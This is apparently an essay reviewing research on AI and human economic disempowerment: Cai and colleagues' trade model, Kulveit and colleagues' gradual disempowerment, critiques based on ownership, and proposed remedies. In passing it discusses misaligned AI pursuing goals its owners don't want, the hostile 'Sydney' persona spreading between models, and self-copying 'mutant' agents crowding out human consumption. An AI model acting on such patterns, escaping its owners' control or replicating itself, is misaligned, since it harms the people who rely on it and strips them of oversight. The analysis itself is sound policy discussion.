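Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* that people might refuse to buy from a superintelligence. In their model, a fixed amount of money circulates among several agents, human or artificial. Each agent divides its money among the sellers, including itself, in fixed proportions, and gets a fixed benefit per dollar from each. It chooses the proportions that give it the greatest benefit per round in the long run, so its choice depends on how much money comes back to it as well as what the money buys.

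For example, suppose a town and an AI company have $100 between them, and the company spends all its money in the town. The town gets 10 units of benefit from each dollar it spends at home and 18 from each dollar it spends on the company's services. If the town buys only at home, it eventually holds all $100 and gets 1,000 units per round. If it buys only from the company, it holds $50 on average and gets an average of 900 units per round. The town therefore does better by buying at home, even though the company's services give it more benefit per dollar. Cai and colleagues prove that, with two agents, neither will buy from the other in equilibrium unless each at least doubles its benefit per dollar by doing so.

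They then consider two powerful AI agents and two people. Every buyer, human or artificial, gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person, so the AIs never buy from people. Money that people spend on AI never comes back to them, so in the long run they would have nothing left to spend. In every equilibrium, the two people trade only with each other, as do the two AIs.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the benefit per dollar is fixed. In an ordinary market, if nobody bought Marta's crates at $0.25 each, she would lower the price, and at some price even a superintelligence would get more for its money from her than from another machine. The model rules out comparative advantage by assuming that the AIs are better value to every buyer. It also leaves out the owners of the AI company, who might spend their profits at the town's bakery. It counts only the very long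 run, though a sick person might sensibly spend her last dollar on a cure. Cai and colleagues say they want to study a growing money supply and buyers who care more about the near future.

The paper is more useful as a description of what could happen if AI companies stopped buying from people. People would then live in something like Restrepo's zone without AI, and would be no worse off than before as long as they kept their land.

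### When states no longer need taxpayers

Workers also have power because others depend on them. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that losing this power would affect far more than wages. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems couldn't run without them. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

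A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to pay for schools, since educated people earn more and so pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, the government would lose very little revenue by closing a school. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which are funded by income such as oil revenue. Their citizens pay little tax and take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

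Elections could continue but might decide less. Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, have them draft the laws, and then rely on them to explain what the laws mean. Governments have also needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. An automated force might never refuse, and it might predict protests early enough to prevent them, so a government would have less to fear if it ignored the voters.

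People also influence the economy by spending. Household spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and the share of income that goes to workers has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. If wages shrank and nothing replaced them, companies would have less reason to make what households want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer but control a shrinking share of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because machines outbid them for land, energy and materials. Restrepo's proof doesn't rule out absolute disempowerment, because it holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources.

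Culture could change in a similar way. Beliefs that badly harmed their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could spread ideas without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues mention "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The episode did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can pass from one model to another.

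The obvious remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and give everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues object that this shifts the burden onto the state. People who had lost their influence as workers would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes and could threaten to stop the payments. The risk is real, but pensioners already live largely on state payments, and governments rarely dare to cut them. It is unclear whether voters would keep the power to deter cuts once most of them lived on such payments and nobody was paying tax on wages.

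### Owners who stay in charge

Critics reply that machines don't own anything. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that states might neglect citizens whose work had lost its value, and that power might pass to a few owners, executives and officials. But it finds few arguments that these people would lose power too, unless their AI systems were misaligned, meaning that the systems pursued goals their owners didn't want. If the systems did as they were told, an automated company would still work for its shareholders, as companies mostly do now.

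Defenders of Kulveit and colleagues answer that someone can formally stay in charge while losing all real control. For example, the British government does a great deal in the king's name without asking him what he wants. But this example also supports the critics, because English kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Charles I fought a civil war and was beheaded, and James II lost his throne in a revolution. If the comparison holds, people should be able to see a loss of control coming, whether or not they can stop it.

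*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* uses a different historical example, European aristocrats. Before the Industrial Revolution, they owned most of the land, then the main form of capital, and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players. New wealth came from factories and railways, and much of it went to people who had started with a small loan and reinvested their profits.

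The essay expects AI to create new forms of capital in the same way. Index funds wouldn't solve the problem, because they mostly hold today's large companies and miss the new firms where growth is fastest. Some of the gains would also go to AI agents, because owners can't fully foresee how much value each agent will create and so can't claim all of it.

Suppose people own 99 percent of all capital, and it grows by 5 percent a year. AI agents own the other 1 percent, which grows by 10 percent a year because it is invested in newer ventures. After a century, people own slightly less than half of all capital but are about 130 times richer. This would be relative disempowerment, but people who owned a share of the capital would be very comfortable unless their rent had risen as fast as their wealth.

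Readers disputed the comparison. One said that the heirs of the European nobility are still very rich on average, but another replied that only a tiny fraction of the old landowning class still lives that way. A third made the better objection that the aristocrats lost ground because the industrialists were working for themselves. If people had loyal AI systems as capable as any others, it would be as if a family that owned a tenth of the capital also had a tenth of all industrialists and workers devoted to making it richer. Leakage also requires AI agents that can keep what they earn, which current law doesn't allow, though Salib and Goldstein want to change that.

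The critics seem right that ownership could keep some people in control if their AI systems are loyal. That condition is demanding, because training doesn't reliably produce the goals that developers want. The argument also barely applies to people who own almost nothing. Marta might feel little difference between losing her influence to a few thousand shareholders and losing it to machines.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Kulveit and colleagues trace many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but in his view they leave out the reactions that would slow the process, such as political movements and open conflict. He adds that people also respond to what they expect to happen, as when a rumour causes a run on a healthy bank. The prospect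 of superintelligence could therefore cause a sudden upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before any such system exists.

There are already signs of this kind of resistance, such as the local opposition that helped to cancel American data-centre projects in early 2026. But Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A strike works only while the employer still needs the strikers, so if people wait until AI has replaced them, as they might while wages are still rising, they will have lost one of their best means of protest.

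### What would keep people included

Ownership would help most directly, because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to buy human work. Marta is $1.50 short for each hour she works. Over 2,000 hours a year that comes to $3,000, which she could get from $60,000 of capital at a 5 percent return. In an economy many times richer than today's, this would be a very small share of the total. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns broadly. Giving people shares might be safer than giving them a yearly payment, since trimming a benefit is easier to do quietly than confiscating property from millions of people.

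Shares are worth something only if courts enforce the owners' rights. Establishing those rights before the new wealth arrives probably helps. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it didn't become the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines how much more the law might have to do. According to a standard theorem in economics, a government can, under certain conditions, reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade. Perrier adds conditions for an economy in which AI systems are more capable than the institutions that supervise them. For example, the AIs must not manipulate what people want, and officials must be able to check that the outcome is genuine. If a sales agent can persuade Marta to want whatever it sells, giving her more money may just make the agent's owner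 richer. Perrier proves that his conditions are enough for the policy to work, but not that it must fail without them, so they are better read as a list of things to protect.

Demand for human services could also keep people employed. Restrepo expects that people might keep working in hospitality, live performance and similar fields, but without rising wages, because charging too much would make their work worth automating. He assumes that enough computing can make up for a missing human touch, for instance with an artificial therapist who knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. This is plausible for therapy, but some customers specifically want a person. A bride who wants her sister to sing at the wedding won't accept a better singer instead. The cost of computing doesn't limit wages for services like that. The customers still need money, however, so this kind of work would mostly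 move income from people who own capital to people who don't.

Scarce computing raises the limit on every other wage. If the computing that replaces an hour of Marta's work cost $4 instead of $0.50, she could earn enough to live on. A tax on computing would have a similar effect, but it would also slow economic growth, and a country that acted alone might lose its data centres to its neighbours. Scarcity is therefore more promising as a way to gain time than as a permanent solution.

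People's place in an automated economy also depends on how closely agent economies are connected to the human one. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some are "mutants" that copy themselves faster than they wear out. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome. All economic activity then consists of AI making more AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

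Alexander thought that a closed loop of this kind could form only by accident, because nobody would have a reason to fund it. In the model, such an accident could spread because buyers would fund the mutants without knowing it. Keeping some agent markets partly sealed, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, could contain the damage. A rule that every agent must have a registered owner who answers for its purchases could also contain it, if inspectors could tell real owners from false names.
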